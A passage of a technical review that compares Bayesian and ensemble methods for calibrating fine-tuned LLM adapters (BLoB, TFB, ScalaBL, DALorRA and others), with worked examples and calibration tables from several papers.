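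In *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, Balabanov and Linander (2024) give these ensembles a Bayesian interpretation and apply it to Mistral-7B. They treat the posterior as a set of narrow peaks, one at each trained member, and use a Gaussian prior centred on the pretrained weights. The prior adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖BA‖² for each adapted matrix, where λ is the prior precision.

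This penalty depends on the product BA because only the product affects the model. Doubling B and halving A leaves every prediction unchanged but would change a penalty on B alone. The same ambiguity affects methods that add noise to A, because B multiplies that noise.

### Laplace-LoRA and BLoB

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* introduces Laplace-LoRA, which applies the Laplace approximation to a single adapter after training. According to Shi and colleagues, it simplifies the curvature matrix H by Kronecker factorisation, which replaces a large matrix with a product of two smaller ones. For an A matrix with 8 rows and 4,096 columns, the full H has about 1.07 billion entries, while the two factors together have about 17 million. This factorisation assumes that curvature splits into one part for A's inputs and another for its outputs.

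BLoB (Bayesian LoRA by backpropagation), from 2024, learns the spread during fine-tuning instead. As Shi and colleagues describe it, every entry of A has its own Gaussian:

A_ij ~ N(M_ij, Ω_ij²)

Training adjusts the means M and the standard deviations Ω of A together. Training also adjusts B, but each entry of B has a single value that is the same in every perturbed copy. Each training step draws one random A. The loss combines the NLL under that draw with a KL divergence that keeps the distribution of A close to a prior. Ω can therefore end up small for entries where noise damages the predictions and stay larger where noise is harmless. At test time, the user draws ten versions of A and averages the resulting predictions.

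*Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that BLoB adds 2,129,920 standard deviations to a rank-8 adapter of 4,466,688 parameters for Llama-3.1-8B.

Since B does not vary, noise in A can change the layer's outputs only in the directions that B spans. For a rank-8 adapter on a layer with 4,096 outputs, there are only 8 such directions. This restriction is in addition to freezing the pretrained weights.

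### Training-free Bayesianization

Shi and colleagues, some of whom also developed BLoB, designed training-free Bayesianization (TFB; NeurIPS 2025) to add uncertainty to already-trained adapters. TFB requires no gradients and replaces BLoB's millions of standard deviations with a single number, σ, for the whole model.

1. Factorise B by singular value decomposition, B = U diag(d) Vᵀ. The r columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the singular values d_1, …, d_r measure how strongly B acts along each of them.
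2. Rewrite the adapter as B′ = U diag(d) and A′ = VᵀA. The product is unchanged, so the model makes the same predictions.
3. Add independent Gaussian noise to A′, with standard deviation σ/d_i for every entry in row i.
4. Search for the largest σ that changes the model's NLL by no more than a set tolerance, 0.3% by default.
5. For each question, draw ten noisy versions of A′ and average the predicted probabilities.

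Dividing by d_i makes the noise equally strong in every direction that B spans. Suppose a rank-2 adapter has singular values of 4 and 0.5, and σ is 0.004. The two rows of A′ receive noise of 0.001 and 0.008, and multiplying by B′ turns both into 0.004. If both rows had received noise of 0.004, the noise in the weight matrix would have been 0.016 in one direction and 0.002 in the other. Doubling B and halving A would also have changed that noise, but it makes no difference to TFB.

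To search for σ, Shi and colleagues take 500 training questions and use the adapter's own answers as labels. They start with a range from 0.001 to 0.015 and try the midpoint, 0.008. If the NLL changes too much, they keep the lower half of the range and try 0.0045. Otherwise, they keep the upper half. After five rounds, the average σ for Llama-3.1-8B was between 0.003 and 0.007 on every dataset.

For an input vector h, the noise shifts the layer's output by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖h‖ in each of the r directions. Unlike in a Laplace approximation, two input vectors with the same norm therefore get equally strong noise, even if only one of them resembles the training data. TFB can still produce more disagreement on unfamiliar questions, but only if the rest of the network is more sensitive to noise on those questions.

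Shi and colleagues also prove a link to variational inference, which chooses the distribution that best balances fit to the data against closeness to a prior. Let l(σ) be the expected NLL with noise of size σ. Variational inference here minimises l(σ) + λ KL, where KL is the divergence from the prior and λ is its weight. The theorem assumes that:

- l(σ) is convex (curves upwards) over a range of small values of σ.
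- The prior is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, and the proof restricts it to the same directions as the noise.
- The prior's standard deviation, σ_p, is larger than every σ in that range.

For a weight matrix with n columns, the divergence is

KL = (nr/2) × [log(σ_p² / σ²) − 1 + σ² / σ_p²]

It falls as σ rises towards σ_p, so minimising it under a limit on NLL is the same as maximising σ under that limit. For every λ, some limit gives both problems the same solution.

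The theorem doesn't show that 0.3% is the right tolerance. Standard variational inference sets λ to 1 divided by the number of training examples. While σ is far below σ_p, doubling it reduces the total KL over the 2.1 million entries of A by about 1.5 million nats, or about 2,300 nats for each of the 640 training questions in WG-S. Guessing gives a loss of only 0.69 nats per question. With a prior as wide as σ_p = 1, which Shi and colleagues mention as a common choice, standard variational inference would therefore add far more noise than the model could withstand. The default tolerance corresponds to a much smaller λ, and only experiments can justify it.

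The prior is also unusual because it is centred on the trained weights. The theorem concerns only how wide the distribution should be, and assumes that those weights are a good centre for it.

### Results on a shared model

Shi and colleagues tested all these methods on Llama-3.1-8B with rank-8 adapters. They applied TFB to an ordinary adapter and to the means BLoB had learned, after discarding BLoB's standard deviations.

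| Method | WG-S accuracy | WG-S ECE | WG-S NLL | OBQA accuracy | OBQA ECE | OBQA NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 77.9% | 0.170 | 0.88 | 87.9% | 0.098 | 0.61 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 78.0% | 0.161 | 0.83 | 87.2% | 0.098 | 0.62 |
| Ensemble of three adapters | 78.8% | 0.147 | 0.75 | 87.4% | 0.082 | 0.45 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 76.1% | 0.042 | 0.56 | 87.9% | 0.089 | 0.94 |
| BLoB, means only | 77.7% | 0.154 | 0.74 | 88.0% | 0.064 | 0.37 |
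| BLoB | 76.5% | 0.099 | 0.58 | 87.6% | 0.029 | 0.34 |
| TFB on the ordinary adapter | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.68 | 88.5% | 0.072 | 0.46 |
| TFB on BLoB's means | 77.8% | 0.082 | 0.55 | 87.8% | 0.027 | 0.33 |

BLoB and TFB applied to BLoB's means did best overall. Their ECEs averaged 0.046 and 0.044 over all six datasets, against 0.121 for the ordinary adapter. Only part of this improvement came from averaging random copies. BLoB's means alone had an average ECE of 0.091, so training with noise had already made the single model less overconfident.

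TFB on an ordinary adapter, the only version that needs no special training, also had an average error of 0.091. That is somewhat lower than the ensemble's 0.102 but about twice the error of the best methods. Someone who downloads an ordinary adapter and applies TFB can expect this smaller improvement.

The ensemble had the highest average accuracy, 85.8% against 85.1% for the ordinary adapter. Its poor calibration may be partly because Shi and colleagues averaged the members' logits instead of their probabilities. If two members give an option a probability of 0.99 and a third gives it 0.01, averaging probabilities gives 0.66, while averaging logits gives 0.82. The small size of the ensemble, which had three members, may also have contributed.

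Laplace-LoRA's results were uneven. The best baseline is the adapter it started from, which Shi and colleagues had trained with slight weight decay. On WG-S, Laplace-LoRA cut ECE from 0.187 to 0.042 and lost 0.9 points of accuracy. On ARC-E, ECE fell only from 0.066 to 0.053, while NLL rose from 0.46 to 1.04. Such a low ECE is hard to reconcile with such a high NLL. With 91% of answers right, a model could reach this NLL by being far too cautious, but its ECE would then be much larger. Otherwise, it must have made some extremely confident mistakes, which the method should prevent. On the older Llama-2-7B, ARC-E accuracy fell from 86.6% to 80.1% and ECE rose from 0.121 to 0.333.

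On WG-S, a model that gave the same answers as TFB on BLoB's means but assigned every answer a confidence of 0.778, its actual accuracy, would have an ECE of zero and an NLL of 0.53, slightly better than the 0.55 in the table. In every other row, too, a constant confidence equal to the method's accuracy would have given a lower NLL.

The comparison is more favourable on OBQA. A constant confidence of 0.878, with the rest divided equally among the other options, would give an NLL of 0.50. TFB on BLoB's means scored 0.33, so its probabilities contained useful information about individual questions. The ordinary adapter scored 0.61, which is still worse than using the constant confidence.

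### When better calibration costs accuracy

More noise lowers confidence, but eventually it changes answers too. Shi and colleagues also tried a version of the search that lets 1% of the answers change, instead of limiting the change in NLL. For BLoB's means on WG-S, this reduced ECE from 0.082 to 0.030, but accuracy fell from 77.8% to 75.3%. On WG-M, ECE rose from 0.038 to 0.074 and accuracy fell from 83.8% to 81.8%.

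Noise can also worsen the calibration of a model that is already well calibrated. With Llama-2-7B, BLoB's means had an ECE of 0.029 on BoolQ, and TFB raised it to 0.054. The tolerance acts like the temperature in temperature scaling, in that one number determines how much confidence the model loses.

When the training set was larger, the cost in accuracy was small. On the six datasets combined, TFB reduced ECE for all four models that Shi and colleagues tested:

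| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 81.4% | 81.3% | 0.045 | 0.012 |
| Llama-3-8B | 86.9% | 86.6% | 0.043 | 0.016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% | 86.5% | 0.047 | 0.011 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 86.9% | 86.6% | 0.051 | 0.017 |

NLL improved by at most 0.02, because these models were only slightly overconfident to begin with. Training for one pass instead of two also reduced the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B, to 0.015, but it lowered accuracy to 85.0%.

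The exact placement of the noise seems to matter little. Adding it only to the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B gave an ECE of 0.011 on the combined data with ten samples, about the same as adding it to every adapted layer. Shi and colleagues also spread the noise over the whole weight matrix instead of only the directions that B spans. Starting from BLoB's means, this gave an ECE of 0.104 on WG-S, against 0.082 for standard TFB, and 0.020 on ARC-E, against 0.024. Restricting the noise to B's directions did not clearly worsen calibration in these tests. However, noise of equal strength in all directions also ignores the training data, so these results don't show how well a distribution over the whole matrix could do if it used that data.

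Zhang and colleagues ran BLoB and TFB again on Llama-3.1-8B to compare them with a method that has far fewer random quantities. On WG-S, TFB's ECE was again 0.082, but its accuracy was 74.7%, about three percentage points below the ordinary adapter's. BLoB had an ECE of 0.088 and an accuracy of 77.3%. Zhang and colleagues' figures for the ensemble, Laplace-LoRA and the ordinary adapter are identical to those of Shi and colleagues, so they don't provide a second test of those methods.

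### Results on shifted questions

The next table shows what happened when Shi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on OBQA and tested it on other subjects.

| Method | ARC-E accuracy | ARC-E ECE | ARC-E NLL | Chemistry ECE | Chemistry NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 86.8% | 0.108 | 0.72 | 0.325 | 1.91 |
| Ensemble of three adapters | 86.6% | 0.072 | 0.44 | 0.189 | 1.40 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 87.2% | 0.078 | 1.11 | 0.145 | 1.27 |
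| BLoB | 87.1% | 0.025 | 0.35 | 0.167 | 1.34 |
| TFB on the ordinary adapter | 85.5% | 0.057 | 0.44 | 0.146 | 1.39 |
| TFB on BLoB's means | 87.6% | 0.036 | 0.35 | 0.185 | 1.36 |

The gains carried over well to ARC-E, where the model was about as accurate as on OBQA. On college chemistry, the ordinary adapter answered 45.8% of questions correctly. If its ECE came entirely from overconfidence, its average confidence was about 0.78. Every method reduced the ECE substantially, but none made the probabilities very informative. Assigning equal probability to all four answers would give an NLL of 1.39, and only Laplace-LoRA did clearly better.

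Some of the improvement in chemistry also came with fewer right answers. The ensemble got 49.7% right and Laplace-LoRA 48.3%, but BLoB got 42.7% and TFB on BLoB's means 39.7%. TFB's low score here mostly reflects BLoB's training, since BLoB's means alone scored 39.9%. These accuracies varied by up to seven points between training runs, so their ranking is uncertain.

TFB's result on the ordinary adapter is particularly sensitive to how σ is chosen. When Shi and colleagues searched for σ with unlabelled test questions instead of training questions, the ECE on OBQA barely changed, from 0.072 to 0.074. On chemistry it rose from 0.146 to 0.297, which is hardly better than the 0.325 of the adapter without noise. They concluded that the choice of questions makes a negligible difference, which holds for OBQA but not for chemistry. The version of the search that limits changed answers gave an ECE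 of 0.236 on chemistry. The table reports 0.146, the lowest of the three.

Wang and colleagues also tested out-of-distribution detection by checking whether their LoRA ensembles of LLaMA-13b gave lower confidence to questions from a different set. In two settings, the AUROC was around 0.5 or lower. They suspected that the models had learned to answer the new questions too, in which case high confidence on them would be partly justified.

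### Ranking errors, and noise that depends on the input

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well BLoB and TFB rank errors on trivia questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered in its own words. They generated answers from several random copies and used the share that matched exactly as the confidence. BLoB had an AUROC of 0.82 and an ECE of 0.045, and TFB had 0.81 and 0.055. Both AUROCs are well above chance, but the comparison doesn't include an ordinary adapter, so it doesn't measure how much the random copies contributed.

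Coscia, Löwe and Welling (2026), in *BaLoRA*, compared uncertainty with error more directly. Their method also adds Gaussian noise to A, but the amount depends on the input x:

A_ij ~ N(M_ij, α(x) M_ij²)

Large entries get more noise than small ones, and α(x) scales all the noise in a layer up or down. A small network computes α(x) from features that a frozen pretrained model extracts from the input. The small network and the adapter train together, using a loss that again combines fit to the data with a KL divergence from a prior.

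Because B is not random, each layer needs only r random numbers per input. It can compute A's average output, add noise to those r values and multiply by B. This gives exactly the same distribution as drawing a full random matrix, and it again confines the noise to the directions that B spans. BaLoRA can therefore treat two inputs of equal length differently, which TFB's noise cannot do. However, a posterior over parameters is one distribution that applies to every input, so a spread that changes with each input fits that definition less well and works more like a learned prediction of the answer's uncertainty.

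Coscia and colleagues ran their main uncertainty test on a materials model rather than a language model. They fine-tuned MOFTransformer, a model of porous crystals called metal–organic frameworks, to predict the band gap, an energy that determines how well a material conducts electricity. They ran the model 100 times per crystal, with new noise each time, and used the variance of the predictions as the uncertainty score. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between this score and the squared error. The correlation is 1 if both rank the crystals in the same order and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

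| Method | Spearman correlation with error |
|---|---|
| BaLoRA | 0.346 |
| Ensemble of LoRA adapters | 0.309 |
| Ensemble of DoRA adapters (a variant of LoRA) | 0.259 |

BaLoRA did better than the LoRA ensemble after a single training run, but only with many predictions per crystal. With 10 predictions per crystal instead of 100, its correlation was about 0.315, almost the same as the ensemble's. Coscia and colleagues call all these correlations moderate. BaLoRA's average error was 0.266 electronvolts, compared with 0.224 for fine-tuning the whole model.

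The BaLoRA paper reports only accuracy for language models. BaLoRA beat ordinary LoRA on all eight commonsense tasks with Llama-3-8B and on seven of them with Llama-2-7B under matched settings. The calibration results come from an image classifier. BaLoRA's ECE was 0.0071 on CIFAR-10, against 0.0081 for LoRA, and 0.0412 on CIFAR-100, against 0.0425. On a set of flower photographs, LoRA's ECE was lower by 0.0001.

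## Calibration tests: subspaces and random rank masks

For each perturbed copy of Llama-3.1-8B, BLoB draws a random number for every entry of the adapter's A matrices, about two million in total. Several later methods randomize far fewer quantities and calibrate the model about as well on multiple-choice questions.

### Subspace inference

Izmailov and colleagues proposed the general idea in *Subspace Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020). As Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, it replaces a distribution over all the weights with a distribution over a short vector z. A matrix P then turns each random z into a full set of weights:

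W = W0 + Pz

Here W0 is the vector of a trained network's weights. P is a matrix with a row for every weight and a column for every entry of z. Only z is random. The columns of P can be, for example, the main directions in which the weights moved during training.

Suppose a network has three weights, W0 = (1.0, 0.5, −0.2), and P has the single column (0.1, −0.1, 0). If z is 2, the copy's weights are (1.2, 0.3, −0.2). If z is −1, they are (0.9, 0.6, −0.2). The third weight never changes, and the first two always add up to 1.5. If the output for an input depends only on that sum, all the copies give the same output, even if the training data barely constrain it. The choice of directions therefore matters as well as their number.

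Zhou and Biyik use subspace inference for active reward learning, in which a model of human preferences helps choose the comparisons that people label next. The model's uncertainty estimates must identify informative comparisons, and good calibration doesn't guarantee that they will.

Storing P is impractical for an LLM. If the model has 8 billion weights and z has ten entries, P has 80 billion entries. The methods below avoid storing P by building the directions from small matrices.

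### ScalaBL: random strengths for the adapter's components

Samplawski and colleagues' method, ScalaBL, places a random vector s between the two LoRA matrices:

W = W0 + B diag(s) A = W0 + s_1 b_1 a_1 + … + s_r b_r a_r

Here diag(s) is a matrix with s on its diagonal, b_j is a column of B and a_j is a row of A. Each product b_j a_j serves as a direction, as each column of P does, so the directions come from the adapter itself. Only s is random. Each of its entries has a Gaussian distribution with a learned mean and standard deviation, while A and B have single learned values that every copy shares. So a random draw can strengthen or weaken a component but can't change its direction.

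ScalaBL learns these values during fine-tuning with the same kind of loss as BLoB. For Qwen2.5-7B with rank-8 adapters, it draws 456 random numbers per copy and needs 912 extra parameters, compared with 1.6 million for BLoB. The next table shows Samplawski and colleagues' results, averaged over the six question sets from the previous section. All the methods use the same base model and 5,000-step training schedule, and BLoB and ScalaBL each average ten copies.

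| Method (Qwen2.5-7B) | Extra trained parameters | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 0 | 87.9% | 0.101 | 0.88 |
| Ensemble of three adapters | 7.5 million | 88.2% | 0.090 | 0.60 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0 | 86.6% | 0.155 | 0.47 |
| BLoB | 1.6 million | 88.0% | 0.037 | 0.29 |
| ScalaBL | 912 | 87.6% | 0.040 | 0.30 |

ScalaBL is almost as well calibrated as BLoB, but about 0.3 percentage points less accurate. Laplace-LoRA's poor average comes from the two ARC sets, where its ECE was above 0.33.

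The advantage over an ordinary adapter was much smaller on Qwen2.5-32B. The ordinary adapter's average ECE was 0.051, compared with 0.044 for ScalaBL, 0.041 for the ensemble and 0.040 for BLoB. ScalaBL's accuracy was 92.4%, below the ordinary adapter's 93.1%, and the ensemble had the highest at 93.3%. If this pattern holds for other models, random adapters have less overconfidence to correct as the base model improves.

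Two further experiments varied the subspace and the distribution within it. In the first, the researchers froze A at random starting values. On WG-M, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 74.6% and ECE rose from 0.036 to 0.067. On ARC-C, both stayed about the same. Freezing A also limits what the adapter can learn, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect on uncertainty.

The second experiment allowed the entries of s to be correlated. ECE rose on five of the six sets, including from 0.089 to 0.133 on WG-S. One might have expected it to fall, because a Laplace approximation that ignores correlations can give the wrong variances. Evidently, a more flexible distribution doesn't ensure better calibration when its shape has to be learned from a few hundred or a few thousand questions.

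### Fixed directions from the pretrained weights

ScalaBL learns its directions during fine-tuning. Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces*, usually fix them beforehand. In the notation used here for LoRA, their update is

W = W0 + BRA

where R is a small square matrix with r rows and columns. They build on LoRA-XS, an earlier method that takes B and A from a singular value decomposition of W0 and trains only R. The fixed matrices thus contain the directions in which the pretrained layer acts most strongly. The random quantity is R, which has 64 entries at rank 8.

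Because R is so small, B-LoRA-XS and L-LoRA-XS can model correlations between its entries, which BLoB does not. B-LoRA-XS uses SWAG, which tracks how R changes late in training. It often worked well with only two directions of correlated variation in the covariance. L-LoRA-XS uses a Laplace approximation around the trained R.

Dubovik and colleagues tested four ways of choosing B and A on RoBERTa-large, an older text model, using four classification tasks:

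- the singular value decomposition of W0
- a version of that decomposition that also considers which inputs the layer receives, so that it preserves the layer's outputs instead of its weights
- a fixed set of cosine waves
- random directions

The two decompositions worked best, and the input-aware one was usually slightly better. Random directions did much worse, especially at rank 8, although the results on the two smallest datasets were noisy. Replacing a diagonal Laplace covariance with a Kronecker-factored one generally helped a little but didn't change which directions worked best. On Llama-2-7B, the decompositions again had the best accuracy and NLL, while ECE showed no clear pattern.

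Dubovik and colleagues also compared B-LoRA-XS with LoRA-SWAG, which applies SWAG to every entry of an ordinary adapter. LoRA-SWAG's posterior had 9.4 million parameters at rank 8, while B-LoRA-XS's had 74,000 at rank 8 and about 700,000 at rank 25. B-LoRA-XS achieved similar or better calibration, typically with 5 to 15 times fewer parameters.

When models trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical were run on film reviews, the average entropy of their predictions was 0.05 for ordinary LoRA, 0.23 for LoRA-XS without randomness, 0.42 for B-LoRA-XS and 0.43 for LoRA-SWAG. Part of the rise in uncertainty therefore came from training fewer parameters, not from sampling. High entropy on unfamiliar text helps to detect such text only if entropy is lower on familiar text.

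### Bayesian-LoRA: small matrices that control the adapter

Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, make both A and B random, but control them mainly through two smaller "inducing" matrices per layer. In their main experiments, each inducing matrix is 9 × 9. Drawing one random A takes four steps:

1. Draw 81 numbers from Gaussians with learned means and standard deviations.
2. Pass them through a normalizing flow, a learned invertible function that gives the distribution a more flexible shape. The result is the inducing matrix U.
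3. Compute T_r U T_c, where T_r and T_c are learned matrices that expand U to the size of A.
4. Add a small amount of Gaussian noise, scaled by a learned number λ of at most 0.03.

The method applies the same steps to B, using a separate inducing matrix. The random quantities are therefore the two inducing matrices and the small added noise. The method adds about 420,000 trained parameters to an adapter that has 4.48 million. BayesLoRA, from *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking*, is a different method that prunes an adapter's rank.

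The researchers also used label smoothing, which trains the model towards probabilities below 1 for the right answers. This could reduce overconfidence by itself, so it matters what happens without the randomness. On OBQA with Llama-2-7B, they shrank the randomness almost to zero and removed the flow:

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 77.7% | 0.098 | 0.71 |
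| Bayesian-LoRA, almost no randomness | 77.8% | 0.098 | 0.70 |
| Bayesian-LoRA without the flow | 79.0% | 0.058 | 0.58 |
| Full Bayesian-LoRA | 81.6% | 0.057 | 0.49 |

The randomness accounts for nearly all of the fall in ECE. The flow improved accuracy and NLL but barely changed ECE.

Lin and colleagues tested larger models on worked solutions to competition mathematics problems. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, ECE fell from 0.122 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.058, while temperature scaling lowered it only to 0.107. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token, ECE fell from 0.090 to 0.063. These figures describe the probabilities within the chain of reasoning, so they don't show that the model's confidence in its final answers was well calibrated.

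The results also depended on ordinary training settings. Tuning the learning rate and weight decay on WG-S lowered ECE from 0.049 to 0.027. Tuning them on WG-M raised accuracy from 74.3% to 76.3%, but also raised ECE from 0.030 to 0.079.

### DALorRA: switching components on and off

Zhang and colleagues use the simplest random quantity of all. In their method, DALorRA (data-adaptive lower-rank adaptation; EMNLP 2026), each component of the adapter has a switch z_j that is either 0 or 1:

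W = W0 + B diag(z) A = W0 + z_1 b_1 a_1 + … + z_r b_r a_r

The formula resembles ScalaBL's, but each component here is either present at full strength or absent. Switching off component j removes column j of B and row j of A. A and B are not random. Each switch is on with its own learned probability σ(φ_j), where σ is the logistic function. A rank-8 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has 520 switches across its layers, so DALorRA adds 520 parameters.

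In a hypothetical example, a single layer with a rank-4 adapter outputs the log-odds of option A over option B. For one question, the frozen weights contribute 0.2, and the adapter's four components contribute 1.5, 0.8, −0.3 and 0.4.

| Switches | Log-odds | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1), the ordinary adapter | 0.2 + 1.5 + 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 2.6 | 0.93 |
| (1, 0, 1, 1) | 0.2 + 1.5 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.8 | 0.86 |
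| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0.2 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 0.67 |
| Average of the two masks | | 0.76 |

The first mask leaves an adapter of rank 3 and the second an adapter of rank 2. Both still give option A the highest probability, but their average prediction is less confident than the ordinary adapter's. The mutual information between the two masks' predictions is 0.03 nats. In a real model, masks act on many layers at once and later layers transform their effects, so the contributions don't simply add up.

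If every switch is off, the pretrained model remains, so DALorRA's copies range from the pretrained model to the fully adapted one. Wang and colleagues found that LLaMA-13b was well calibrated before fine-tuning, so DALorRA may reduce overconfidence partly by weakening the adapter.

#### Learning the probabilities

Training needs to know how a small change in φ_j affects the loss, but a switch that jumps between 0 and 1 provides no usable gradient. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace it during training with a Gumbel-sigmoid variable, which can take values in between:

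z = σ((φ + ε) / τ), where ε = log u − log(1 − u)

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, and the temperature τ sets how close z usually is to 0 or 1. If φ is 0 and τ is 0.5, then u = 0.8 gives z = 0.94 and u = 0.3 gives z = 0.16. As τ approaches zero, z becomes either 0 or 1, with probability σ(φ) of being 1. At test time, DALorRA draws ten masks containing only zeros and ones and averages the predicted probabilities.

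The loss adds the NLL under random masks to a KL divergence that pulls every probability towards the same prior value, p0. If p0 is 0.5, the divergence is at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, for one switch and about 360 nats for all 520. With TFB's prior, doubling a small σ can change the divergence by about 1.5 million nats. Having few random quantities makes it harder for the prior to outweigh the data, which may be why DALorRA's results changed little for a reasonable range of p0.

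#### Results and the test against rank dropout

Zhang and colleagues' main comparison uses Llama-3.1-8B with rank-8 adapters. The table shows their results averaged over the six question sets. BLoB, TFB and the sampled version of DALorRA each use ten copies.

| Method (Llama-3.1-8B) | Extra parameters | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 0 | 85.1% | 0.121 | 0.73 |
| BLoB | 2,129,920 | 84.5% | 0.047 | 0.43 |
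| TFB | 1 | 84.3% | 0.049 | 0.42 |
| DALorRA, ten masks | 520 | 85.1% | 0.041 | 0.43 |
| DALorRA, single run | 520 | 85.1% | 0.074 | 0.47 |

DALorRA had the lowest average ECE without losing accuracy, but its lead over BLoB and TFB is small and doesn't extend to NLL.

The single run involves no sampling, because it multiplies each component by its probability of being on. It achieves more than half of the total fall in ECE. So, as with BLoB, much of the improvement comes from training with noise, and the rest comes from averaging the copies.

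On WG-M, DALorRA's ECE was only 0.033, but its NLL was 0.51. If it had given every answer a confidence of 82.7%, equal to its accuracy, its NLL would have been 0.46. DALorRA must therefore have made some very confident mistakes.

To test whether learning the probabilities matters, Zhang and colleagues also trained adapters with a fixed amount of rank dropout. They switched off K of the eight components at random for each training batch, trying values of K up to 7, and again averaged ten masks at test time. DALorRA did better than fixed dropout even at the best K. The best K also differed between datasets. Heavy masking severely reduced accuracy on WG-M and OBQA but slightly improved it on ARC-E.

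This is good evidence that learned probabilities are better than one fixed rate for every layer. It doesn't show whether DALorRA benefits from finding a suitable overall rate for each dataset or from giving different components different rates. Testing a version with a single learned rate would distinguish these explanations.

DropLoRA, an earlier method, drops ranks at a fixed rate during training and stops afterwards. Its ECE on OBQA was 0.102, slightly worse than the ordinary adapter's 0.098, while DALorRA's single run had 0.038. So fixed-rate dropout during training wasn't enough here to reduce overconfidence.

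Sparsity without sampling did well in one of the shifted tests. SoRA learns a fixed strength for each component and pushes many of these strengths to zero. After training on OBQA, it had an ECE of 0.139 and an NLL of 1.16 on college chemistry, compared with 0.146 and 1.25 for DALorRA. Both were about 50% accurate. On ARC-C, however, SoRA's accuracy after the same training was only 69.8%, compared with 81.6% for DALorRA.

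DALorRA also barely improved on BLoB's error ranking. On the open-ended trivia questions, its AUROC was 0.821, compared with 0.819 for BLoB. This difference is much smaller than the variation between BLoB's runs, which was about 0.015.

### Comparisons across papers

Three of these methods have results for Llama-2-7B on the same six question sets. Training settings differ between papers, so only rows from the same paper are directly comparable.

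| Paper | Method | Extra trained parameters | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samplawski and colleagues | Ordinary adapter | 0 | 79.0% | 0.181 | 1.41 |
| | BLoB | 2.1 million | 77.4% | 0.050 | 0.52 |
| | ScalaBL | about 1,000 | 78.1% | 0.054 | 0.51 |
| Lin and colleagues | Ordinary adapter | 0 | 75.9% | 0.180 | 1.42 |
| | Temperature scaling | 1 | 75.7% | 0.064 | 0.60 |
| | Laplace-LoRA | 0 | 76.1% | 0.048 | 0.57 |
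| | BLoB | 2.1 million | 77.6% | 0.051 | 0.53 |
| | Bayesian-LoRA | 420,000 | 78.0% | 0.050 | 0.56 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ordinary adapter | 0 | 77.7% | 0.197 | 1.62 |
| | BLoB | 2.1 million | 76.5% | 0.060 | 0.56 |
| | DALorRA | 520 | 76.9% | 0.043 | 0.54 |

In the comparisons of BLoB with ScalaBL and DALorRA, each method uses ten copies at test time. Bayesian-LoRA uses four, compared with ten for BLoB.

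Rows from different papers shouldn't be ranked against each other, because the same method's score can vary between papers. BLoB's ECE on WG-S was 0.056 in Samplawski and colleagues' tests, 0.094 in Lin and colleagues' table and 0.112 in Zhang and colleagues'. That range is wider than the gap on WG-S between BLoB and the new method in any of the three papers.

All three new methods come close to BLoB or do slightly better, with between 5 and 4,000 times fewer extra parameters. But temperature scaling also removes most of the excess ECE, with one fitted number and no random copies. It had a lower NLL than Bayesian-LoRA on both WinoGrande sets. On WG-S, Bayesian-LoRA's NLL was 0.79, worse than the 0.69 from giving both options equal probability, despite an ECE of only 0.049. We therefore can't tell from calibration on familiar questions how many random quantities a good estimate needs. The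 ScalaBL and DALorRA experiments don't include temperature scaling.

The shifted tests are more informative, because a temperature fitted to one kind of question may not suit another. Lin and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on the elementary science of OBQA and tested it on four groups of subjects from MMLU:

| Subject | Temperature scaling, ECE | Laplace-LoRA, ECE | BLoB, ECE | Bayesian-LoRA, ECE | Temperature scaling, NLL | Bayesian-LoRA, NLL |
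|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 0.164 | 0.145 | 0.126 | 0.111 | 1.31 | 1.22 |
| Engineering | 0.161 | 0.128 | 0.223 | 0.204 | 1.32 | 1.26 |
| Law | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.253 | 0.165 | 1.65 | 1.42 |
| Health | 0.174 | 0.176 | 0.164 | 0.129 | 1.36 | 1.20 |

Bayesian-LoRA had a lower NLL than temperature scaling on all four groups and a lower ECE on three. The ECE of temperature scaling also varied by about 0.05 between training runs. On law, Bayesian-LoRA's NLL was still slightly higher than the 1.39 from guessing.

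These results suggest that Bayesian-LoRA has a benefit that a single temperature does not, but they don't show that the benefit comes from disagreement between its copies. Bayesian-LoRA also trains a different adapter, which was more accurate on three of the four groups. Applying temperature scaling to that adapter's average weights would be a fairer comparison.

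## Out-of-distribution tests: ensembles of pruned attention heads

Hydra Ensembles (Gabetni et al., ICLR 2026) varies a model's attention heads instead of adding noise to an adapter. It prunes (removes) different heads from copies of one pretrained transformer and merges the copies into a single network. The main test is whether this network is less confident about out-of-distribution inputs.

### Earlier ensembles that share weights

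Several earlier methods also fit an ensemble into roughly one network.

- BatchEnsemble gives all members one weight matrix W, and each member multiplies it entry by entry by its own rank-1 matrix. Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, needed only 10% more parameters for four members than for one. All members can run in one pass if the user repeats each batch of inputs once per member, as *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) explains.
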